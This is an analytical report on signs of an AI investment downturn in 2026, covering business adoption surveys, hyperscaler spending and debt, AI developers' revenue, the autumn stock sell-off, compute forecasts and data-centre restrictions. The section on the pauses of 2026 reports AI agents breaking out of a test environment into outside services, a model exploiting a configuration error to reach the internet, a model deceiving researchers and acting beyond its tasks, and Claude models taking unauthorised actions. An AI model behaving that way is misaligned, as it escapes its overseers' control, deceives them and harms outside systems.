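Companies in the United States seem to be using more AI even when they are unhappy with their returns. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the share that said they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%, so results from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

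The new series has kept rising. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 17% to 20% between December and May. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey's data by Kent Applied, which sells AI services, shows 24.6% by early October 2026.

An apparent decline in AI use at large companies turned out to be a false alarm. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo published a chart of Census data that seemed to show the decline. A year later, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart and found that use had risen steadily during 2026, reaching 40.7% among businesses with at least 250 employees.

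The survey measures how many businesses use AI, not how much each one uses it. A shop whose owner asked a chatbot one question counts the same as a bank with thousands of AI agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, finds that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 accounted for 32% of employment. Workers also use AI that their employers may not know about. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. Businesses' use of AI is also often limited. In a survey of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, reported in the Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully built it into their main operations.

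Businesses have recently predicted their use of AI much more accurately than its effects. According to TechInformed, a government working paper found that just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months. Just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. These figures show no sign that companies tried AI, found it useless and dropped their plans.

Payment records are more mixed. Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, tracks the payments of more than 85,000 American firms. Inc. Russia reports that their spending on AI reached a record in October 2026 but grew by only 1.65% that month, and that engineering departments were spending less than at their summer peak. Falling prices partly explain this. The average price of a million tokens fell by 21% that month, so if all the money had gone on tokens, firms would have bought about 29% more of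 them.

Spending in Ramp's data is also highly concentrated. The median firm spent about $16 per employee in October, while the median among the top 1% spent about $10,200. Ramp's chief economist estimates that this top 1% supplies 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in the sample. Many of them are technology companies, financial firms and start-ups that depend on investors' money. If they lost confidence, AI companies could lose most of this income with little change in the Census figure. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, but the concentration is so extreme that AI companies probably also rely on a small share of business customers outside the sample.

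Growing use doesn't prove satisfaction either. Some employers require it. He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt AI tools. Other people like the tools whether or not they save time. One developer told METR about feeling torn over joining the second trial because "I really like using AI!" An employer might keep paying for that reason alone while the subscription is cheap, but at hundreds of dollars a month for each engineer, it is more likely to ask what it is getting for the money.

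By the test set out earlier, disillusionment means that paying customers cancel or shrink their contracts and cite poor results. The fifth of McKinsey's respondents who had limited their use of AI because of running costs come closest, but their complaint was about cost rather than results, and most respondents still expected to spend more. Up to October 2026, there is good evidence of disappointing returns but very little evidence of customers leaving. Nearly all of this evidence dates from before the worst of the autumn's fall in AI shares, and none of these surveys asked companies whether they would renew their contracts.

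## Evidence from investment, revenue and markets

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but a fall in share prices reduces spending on research only if companies then buy fewer chips, run fewer experiments or employ fewer researchers. How likely they are to do so depends on how they fund this spending.

### The size of the build-out

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest hyperscalers, spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, an October 2026 opinion article in The Business Times, puts the figure at roughly $700 billion for 2026 and close to $1 trillion for 2027, most of it for data centres and chips. The 2027 figure is a projection from before the worst of the sell-off.

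Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres out of their own profits. The usual measure of this is free cash flow, the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. Singh reports in *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* that free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet in the latest quarter. Amazon's deficit was nearly $35 billion, compared with a surplus of $430 million a year earlier. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion.

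Borrowing fills much of the gap. Hyperscalers sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Business Times. Companies also make commitments that don't appear as debt in their main accounts. For example, a separate company borrows to build a data centre and a hyperscaler signs a long lease, and its payments cover the loan. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing" because the lease works much like a debt.

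Estimates of these hidden commitments vary widely. Singh cites a Nikkei Asia study from earlier in 2026 that put them at $1.65 trillion for five companies, more than the $1.35 trillion of debt on their balance sheets. The European Central Bank (ECB) estimated over $4 trillion at the end of June, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. The two studies probably counted different contracts. By either estimate, reported debt leaves out most of what the companies owe.

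The ECB's estimate comes from its November 2026 Financial Stability Review, a twice-yearly report on threats to the financial system. Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the review also cites forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in total capital spending by the largest American technology companies by 2030. The ECB did not call AI a bubble, and it accepted that hyperscalers' earnings had so far broadly kept up with expectations. It was more worried about how these companies finance their spending. Many of the debts last longer than the chips they pay for. If a company sells a ten-year bond to buy chips that stay profitable for four years, it has to replace the chips at least once before it has repaid the bond.

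The review also reflects a change in the ECB's view of the danger. In a speech on 16 November, reported by Bentzien in *Vujcic*, the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said that a year earlier the bank had mainly worried that overpriced shares might fall suddenly. He said it still worried about this, but AI companies' growing use of debt since then meant that lenders could lose money too. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB considered in the review that euro area banks were well placed to absorb a shock, but saw weaker safeguards among investment funds and other non-bank lenders.

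### Circular financing

In a circular deal, a supplier gives money to a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products. The Business Times describes such a deal between Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and OpenAI. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which will fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of leases on a data-centre campus where OpenAI will use the chips.

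If OpenAI spends the whole $30 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $30 billion in sales, but the money was its own, and it has in effect swapped chips for a share of OpenAI. If OpenAI's customers later pay enough to cover its costs, Nvidia gains from both the sales and the shares. If they don't, Nvidia loses a customer, its stake in OpenAI falls in value, and it may have to pay rent on the campus. The full guarantee is slightly less than Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion. Nvidia could probably survive paying it, but its other customers would be in trouble at the same time.

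Nvidia has a similar relationship with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, sells it chips and has agreed to pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. Quartz (2026) reports a BIS warning that companies often disclose the terms of such deals poorly, and that borrowers might pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

OpenAI earns tens of billions of dollars a year from people and businesses with no stake in Nvidia, so at least some of the demand for AI is real. But circular financing makes chip sales a poor measure of that demand, because sales can keep rising for as long as the supplier is willing to fund them. Makers of telephone equipment lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s, and their sales looked healthy until the customers failed. Croucher reports that after the sell-off began, Nvidia said it would be "disciplined and selective"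 about financing customers. This is one of the few signs so far of a company planning to put less money into the build-out.

### Revenue beside spending

The best public accounts of an AI developer are in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter figures a week later. US rules require an outside auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus but not the quarterly ones, so the figures for 2025 are more reliable than those for 2026.

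Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $11.56 billion in the second. Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with about $6.8 billion in the second. Growth therefore slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms, though a 47% rise in three months is still extremely fast.

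Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion in nine months is a poor measure of its running costs. In the first half of the year, $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Holders can exchange these notes for shares, so when Anthropic becomes more valuable, the value of what it owes them rises. Accountants record the increase as a loss, although no cash has left the company. Anthropic's operating result, which excludes these changes, went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

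By the test set out at the start, Anthropic's customer figures are strong evidence against disillusionment up to the end of September. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from just over 950 a year before. However, some of those customers are probably start-ups paying with investors' money.

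Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Its purchase agreements and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly over the seven years from 2027 to 2033, the payments would be $128 billion a year, almost twice its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Two more quarters of 47% growth would raise revenue above that level, but if growth stopped, Anthropic could not meet the commitments from revenue alone.

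OpenAI has published no accounts of this kind. The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that the company's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook (republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, 2026). OpenAI calculates the figure by adding its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use, and no auditor checks it.

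OpenAI's revenue probably stopped growing for two months in the autumn rather than falling, although reports of its September revenue differ. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported late that month that annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, which would make the November figure a drop of nearly 30%. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that the company had ended September with close to $50 billion, and a source had given Reuters the same figure in October, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

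The Journal's sources blamed much of the slowdown on a lacklustre response to GPT-6.2. The model was better and much cheaper to use than its predecessor by OpenAI's own measurements, but a cheaper model brings in less money unless customers use it more. Two months is also too short a period to establish a trend. In April, The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reportedly misses key growth and revenue targets* (2026) covered an earlier Journal report of missed targets and cancelled subscriptions. Shares in OpenAI's investor SoftBank fell nearly 10% after that report, but OpenAI's sales sped up in the third quarter.

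The table sets these figures beside those of the largest suppliers.

| Company | Measure | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, which an auditor must check |
| Anthropic | Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | From the prospectus, but normally unaudited |
| OpenAI | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Press report |
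| OpenAI | Annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Annualised AI revenue, combined | $60–70 billion | The companies' own measure, from The Business Times |
| Nvidia | Revenue, latest quarter | $115.8 billion | Quarterly results, normally unaudited |

Adding these amounts would count some money more than once. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, so some money appears in both companies' revenue, and most of Nvidia's revenue is other companies' capital expenditure.

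The Business Times compares Microsoft's and Amazon's $60–70 billion of AI revenue with their combined capital spending of about $400 billion in 2026. That exaggerates the gap, because a data centre bought this year will earn money for several years, though how many is disputed. The article estimates that a chip has two to five years before newer ones make it uneconomic. ServerNews' *$100-млрд мегасделка NVIDIA и OpenAI* reports that the investor Michael Burry accuses chip companies of overstating how long their products last, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that six-year-old chips are still running at full capacity. A $100 chip has to earn $50 a year to pay for itself over two years, but only about $17 a year over six. If chips last only two years, current revenue is far too low, but if they last six, a few more years of growth could be enough.

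### The sell-off

Some analysts had expected a fall, though not so soon. In September the research firm Capital Economics guessed that an AI bubble would begin to burst in 2027, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached its record high on 6 October.

Suppliers' shares fell first. In the month to 23 October, an index of chipmakers lost 14% and CoreWeave's shares fell more than 38%. Results from the large technology companies then made investors more anxious. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell 13%, their largest one-day drop, after it reported weak search revenue and a second quarter of negative free cash flow. The Nasdaq 100, which consists mostly of technology companies, ended October down 6.7%.

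Lenders became nervous at about the same time. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower fails to repay, so its price rises when investors see more risk. By the end of October, insuring $100 of debt from the chip company Broadcom this way cost about $1.75 a year, the highest closing price on record. Insuring the same amount of Alphabet's debt cost about 84 cents. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, those prices would imply yearly default risks of roughly 3% and 1.4%. Investors wanted more compensation for the risk of default, though they did not expect either company to fail soon.

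There was more bad news in November, including election wins by politicians who wanted to slow data-centre construction and Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia amid a personal scandal that raised questions about national security. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in the largest share offering to date. The Journal reported proceeds of $81 billion, while an AFP report in Daily Sabah gave $91 billion. The shares rose 17% on the first day and fell more than 8% on the second.

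That second day, Friday 20 November, was the worst of the sell-off. The broader Nasdaq index fell 5.28%, erasing its gains for the year. It lost 10% over the week, its steepest weekly fall since March 2020, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week*, an NPR report. Fakti.bg (2026) gives the weekly fall as 5.3%, but that looks like Friday's fall alone. By then the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its October record and Nvidia was 48% below its peak for the year.

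Prices partly recovered the next week. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and the company's shares rose sharply. Anthropic's shares had at one point fallen below their offer price, but by 3 December they were trading 45% above it.

Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) recorded falls of nearly 8% for Nvidia and 11.8% for CoreWeave during trading on Friday 4 December, after a report about OpenAI's revenue. Investors had also heard that Nvidia might file its quarterly report late.

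### How much of the fall was about AI

The sell-off coincided with a rise in interest rates. The US Federal Reserve raised them in September for the first time in more than three years, and by late November the government was paying nearly 5% a year to borrow for ten years. Higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance. They also reduce the present value of future profits, even if profit forecasts stay the same.

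A market fall led by AI shares does not prove that investors have lost faith in AI, because rising interest rates could also cause it. When rates rise, investors want a higher return, which reduces the present value of distant profits more than that of near ones. If investors want 8% a year, a profit of $100 ten years from now is worth $46 today (100/1.08¹⁰). If they want 9%, it is worth $42, or about 9% less, while a profit due next year loses only about 1% of its value. AI companies expect most of their profits far in the future, so their shares should fall more than others when rates rise.

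Nvidia's leadership crisis also makes the market evidence harder to interpret. Its shares fell 23% in the week to 20 November, although it had just reported that revenue had more than doubled in a year. They jumped when Huang returned, which suggests that part of the fall had little to do with demand for chips. Because Nvidia is so large, a fall in its shares pulls down every index that contains it.

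But neither interest rates nor Huang's resignation can explain the whole sell-off. Chipmakers and CoreWeave had fallen heavily by 23 October, before Huang resigned. Alphabet fell 13% in one day because of its own results, though one of the disappointments was in search rather than AI.

Trading on 4 December is the clearest case of investors reacting to doubts about AI revenue. Weak employment figures that morning led traders to expect fewer rate rises, and the ten-year rate fell from 5.07% to 5.01%, which should have helped AI shares. Most American shares rose, according to the Associated Press, but AI shares fell. In Tokyo, SoftBank was up 15% early in the day but closed down 7% after the news about OpenAI. Nvidia's possible late filing can explain some of its own fall but hardly SoftBank's.

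Investors' doubts were mostly about profit. In interviews and notes from these weeks, fund managers and analysts asked whether revenue would arrive soon enough to justify the spending, though many also said they thought the technology was real. According to Fakti.bg, James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal thought a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers had already burst but could not tell whether a larger AI bubble was deflating too. This is disillusionment with AI as an investment, and it could lead investors to withdraw money without losing confidence in what the models can do.

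### Whether money and people have left

Withdrawal, as defined at the start, requires spending to halve and stay down for at least two years. Nobody could have observed that by December 2026, but it is possible to check whether companies had begun to cut spending by then.

The large companies were mostly still looking for more money to spend. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta aimed to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares and that SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. Singh reports that Meta's future spending commitments had reached $825 billion and Alphabet's more than $1 trillion. Because contracts are expensive to break, these commitments can support spending for years after enthusiasm fades, and they are weak evidence that managers would make the same decision today.

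Smaller companies and new investors pulled back sooner. Several companies postponed their stock market listings in October. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) mentions the Australian data-centre company Firmus, which backed out of a planned listing. OpenAI shrank its latest funding round and accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below its original target. Even so, ECB staff estimated that American listings would raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025. Much of that total comes from two offerings, by SpaceX and Anthropic, so it is weak evidence of whether a small AI start-up could still find investors.

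Opponents of data centres had more visible effects than investors did. Local opposition blocked or delayed about $200 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, according to a count cited by The Business Times. Those delays came before the sell-off and had a different cause, so they shouldn't count as investors withdrawing money.

There is no sign yet of researchers leaving in large numbers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up about 170% from a year earlier. But Anthropic is the fastest-growing large developer, and the figure predates the worst of the sell-off. Layoffs would probably begin at start-ups about to run out of cash.

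Academic measures respond too slowly to give early warning of a winter. A paper submitted to a conference in January describes experiments funded months earlier, and a public research grant usually runs for several years. After the boom of the 1980s, attendance at AI conferences took about thirteen years to reach its lowest point. Venture capital totals are also delayed, and those for the last quarter of 2026 won't appear until 2027. Steady numbers on any of these measures in December 2026 could mean either a brief correction or the first months of a winter.

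### From share prices to experiments

A crash can reduce research in several steps, and at each one something may absorb the shock.

When a company's valuation falls, it has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. Investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in October and at about $1.5 trillion a week later. To raise $81 billion, a company would have to sell 4.1% of itself at the higher valuation and 5.4% at the lower one. Existing owners would dislike this, but it wouldn't stop the company from raising the money. A developer is in serious difficulty only when investors won't buy shares at any price its owners will accept.

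If a hyperscaler has to pay one percentage point more in interest on $100 billion of new bonds, its interest bill rises by $1 billion a year, which is small compared with a capital budget of well over $100 billion. CoreWeave and other companies that borrow heavily to buy chips are much less able to absorb higher interest costs. Lenders could also refuse to renew these companies' loans, which would force some of them to cancel orders or close.

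A fall in orders would affect chipmakers after a delay. ServerNews reports that Nvidia warned in a late 2025 filing that customers who couldn't get enough capital or electricity might delay or shrink their projects. Nvidia orders parts more than a year ahead, often under contracts it can't cancel, so a sudden drop in demand would leave it with unsold stock. It might then cut prices, which would hurt Nvidia but let surviving AI labs buy more compute for the same money.

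AI developers use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to run experiments. Serving customers brings in money immediately, while most experiments bring in none, so a developer short of cash has a strong reason to cut experiments first. OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to Business Recorder's *OpenAI’s first-half revenue rises 16% to about $4.3 billion, The Information reports* (2025). That was about one and a half times its revenue, so it could not have paid for the research without investors.

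OpenAI's revenue is much larger now, but so are its commitments. It has agreed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026. Spread evenly over four years, the payments would come to about $188 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and OpenAI had no other costs, it would be short by $138 billion a year and would use up its reserves in a little over eleven months. The payments probably start lower and rise, which would give it longer, and OpenAI could also renegotiate them or sell spare capacity. Even so, the company depends heavily on either renewed growth or further investment.

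OpenAI's suppliers also depend on it. Oracle has a contract worth around $300 billion to provide OpenAI with computing. If OpenAI asked to pay more slowly, Oracle would have less money to repay its own lenders, and they might lend less to the next data-centre project. The ECB and the BIS worry about circular deals largely because one company's trouble can spread to others like this.

### Halving spending while compute grows

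Even a large cut in capital expenditure would not immediately reduce the compute available for research, because that money buys new chips and existing ones would keep working.

Suppose the industry spent $100 billion on chips in 2023, $200 billion in 2024, $400 billion in 2025 and $700 billion in 2026, then halved its spending to $350 billion a year. Suppose also that every chip works for four years, counting the year of purchase, and that nobody bought chips before 2023. These numbers are invented but roughly follow the pace of the boom. The table shows the total compute in use at the end of each year, with 2026 set to 100.

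| Year | Spending | Compute if chips don't improve | Compute if each year's chips give 40% more per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $700 billion | 100 | 100 |
| 2027 | $350 billion | 118 | 140 |
| 2028 | $350 billion | 129 | 192 |
| 2029 | $350 billion | 125 | 252 |
| 2030 | $350 billion | 100 | 310 |

Compute keeps growing in 2027 because the industry buys $350 billion of new chips and retires only the $100 billion bought in 2023. If chips don't improve, total compute starts to fall in 2029. If performance per dollar improves by 40% a year, doubling about every two years, total compute triples by 2030 despite the cut.

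The result depends heavily on how long chips remain worth running. If that were only two years, compute would grow by about 21% in 2027 and then stop growing in 2028, even with the 40% improvement. The result also assumes that someone can pay for electricity and staff. A bankrupt data centre might stand idle for months while its creditors argue over who owns it.

Research could still slow down, because progress has depended on compute growing very quickly. In the example with improving chips, total compute grows by about 165% during 2026 but only 40% in 2027. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled the effect of such a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They noted that compute and METR's time horizon had both grown at steady exponential rates since 2019, and assumed that better algorithms come largely from experiments, which need compute.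 From this they derived that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's growth rate.

In the example, the model implies a large slowdown. Compute's exponential growth rate falls to about 35% of its 2026 level (ln 1.40 ÷ ln 2.65). If time horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months, they would then double about every ten months. Two years at that pace could well meet the test for a stall, even though nothing would be wrong with the methods themselves.

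The model may be too pessimistic. It assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute, but researchers with less compute might look harder for efficient methods. It also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will speed up research on their own. In addition, the model concerns the compute used to develop AI systems, while the table counts all chips. A developer could therefore protect its experiments by serving fewer free users. But if customers kept using more AI while the supply of chips grew slowly, serving them could take a larger share of that supply and leave less for research.

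### Railways, fibre and chips

People who expect AI to survive a crash often point to earlier investment booms. Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors, but the railways stayed in use. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies spent about $500 billion on networks, including far more optical fibre than anyone needed. By 2001 only a small percentage of the fibre laid in America was in use. WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies collapsed, and by 2002 the Nasdaq had lost almost 80% of its value, but internet traffic eventually filled the cables.

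These cases are good evidence that investors can lose most of their money on a technology that later succeeds. They also show that the first few months of a decline are a poor guide to its eventual size. By the end of 2000, the S&P 500 had fallen nearly 15% from its peak, only slightly more than it had lost by 20 November 2026, and the worst losses of the dot-com crash were still to come.

The main difference is how long the equipment lasts. Railway track and fibre stayed useful for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply from bankrupt companies and wait for demand to grow. A data centre's buildings and power supply will also last, but its chips may be worth little after five years. If AI demand took as long to catch up with capacity as fibre demand did, most chips bought in 2026 would be obsolete by then.

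Today's largest spenders on AI are in better financial shape than many dot-com companies were. Hank Smith of the investment firm Haverford Trust made this point to NPR, saying he did not expect companies such as Meta and Apple to go out of business. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft had profitable businesses before the AI boom and could fall back on them. These businesses protect the companies more than they protect AI research, because a company that doesn't depend on AI can stop funding it.

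The analogy also blurs the difference between spreading a technology and improving it. A railway company could carry more passengers on existing track without inventing anything, and websites could reach more people over cables already in the ground. AI could spread this way too. A trained model is a file that doesn't wear out, and businesses could spend years learning to use the models of 2026 on ever cheaper chips. But training a much better model takes new experiments and a lot of new compute. After a crash, AI could become more common in offices and hospitals every year while research at the leading laboratories slowed for lack of money.

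## Slowdowns caused by safety pauses, regulation and scarce supply

Research can also slow while investors are still willing to pay for it. A developer may hold back a model because it is dangerous or ignores instructions. A town may refuse a data centre, or a developer may wait a year for chips. Any of these would slow measured progress, and outsiders could easily conclude that the methods had stopped improving.

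### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that some larger runs waited longer than two weeks.

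A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models altogether. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the models now train without internet access.

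During the second pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. People had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In internal tests, however, it tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned for a better model.

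In mid-August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training because its Claude models had taken unauthorised actions, as Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as a temporary halt to reinforcement learning.

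On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate their pace, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting the evaluators in, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei's sequel of 30 November went further. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

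| Company | What it held back | How long | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models planned for release | Two weeks in the summer | Ended |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Ended |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Ended |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra |
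| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in the summer | Full restart unconfirmed |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Continuing |
| Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | No end date reported | Continuing |

Pauses this short have a limited effect. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, and a six-week pause stops progress completely. After the pause, that length would still double every 3.6 months, but at any later date it would be about 23% shorter than without the pause (1 − 2^(−42/110), with both periods in days). If a developer stopped for six weeks after every six months of work, the doubling time would rise to about 4.4 months, which would be a noticeable slowdown but not a stall by the test set out at the start.

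The calculation overstates the effect of the pause itself, because smaller experiments continued. It also leaves out lasting demands on compute and staff time. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. Staff who move to safety work have less time to make models more capable.

A company could also blame safety for a delay that had another cause, since it is more flattering to say that a model is too powerful to release than to admit that a training run failed. Anthropic had been listed on the stock market for less than two weeks when it announced its November delay, so it had a reason to care how investors would interpret the news. GPT-6.2 Astra's quick arrival makes it less likely that OpenAI did this. For Anthropic, the best outside evidence is METR's investigation that autumn, which found that the company's models were improving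 faster than before.

### What voters and governments decided

Local voters in the United States have put firmer limits on data centres than any national politician has. On 3 November 2026, they considered 41 local measures in ten states and favoured new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Over the year to early November, voters favoured greater limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia cited in *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026).

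Press accounts disagree about how strict the measures are. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerates when it says that voters everywhere except Harwood banned data centres or halted all planned ones. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that specifically voted for a ban and a halt to planned facilities. One measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many other measures cap a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or last for a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that are already approved.

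For AI, though, a cap can have much the same effect as a ban. If each AI chip needs about two kilowatts, including cooling, a 25-megawatt site can run about 12,500 of them, while the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands. The National Law Review says these caps exclude the biggest campuses. A company can still build in another town, so the local votes probably delay construction and raise its cost more than they limit how much is built nationally. The effect would be larger if whole states adopted similar rules.

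Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres, and a 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut power to large new users during emergencies. Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), but she doesn't take office until January. In Ohio, a statewide measure failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot, though 21 local restrictions passed.

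Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI and slower construction of data centres, NHPR reports. The new Congress meets in January, and President Trump, who supports data centres, can veto its bills. Amodei's proposal for regulators who could block risky training or releases also needs legislation.

Investors reacted before any federal law had changed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% on 5 November. The Dow Jones index had risen 3% the day before, once the main election results were known, so the election alone probably does not explain the fall.

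Voters objected to data centres mostly because of electricity bills, water use, noise and lost farmland. Someone can oppose a data centre for these reasons and still use a chatbot every day, so the results are poor evidence of disillusionment with AI itself.

### Power and memory chips

Even a data centre with local approval needs a connection to the grid. In November 2025, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that power was a bigger problem than a surplus of computing, and that Microsoft could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, forecast in April 2025 that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. It estimated that building a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, and that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects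 were at risk of delay.

Memory is also scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Micron says that making it takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. The company said in December 2025 that supply would stay tight beyond 2026. In February 2026, Lip-Bu Tan, the head of Intel, said memory suppliers had told him the shortage would not ease until 2028.

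All these forecasts predate the sell-off. Memory makers also benefit when customers expect a shortage, because worried customers sign longer contracts and accept higher prices. New factories take years to build, so supply cannot grow quickly, but demand could fall within months if AI companies cancelled orders. An early end to the shortage could therefore be a first sign of an AI winter, even though it would help phone makers.

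### Telling these slowdowns from a winter

If safety is the reason for a delay, the models that a developer holds back should keep improving. Evaluators inside the company can check this directly, but the public can judge only after the next release. Suppose Anthropic releases nothing until the middle of 2027. If its next model is much better than today's, the methods were still working during the pause. If it is barely better than models that rivals released in the meantime, safety was probably not the only problem.

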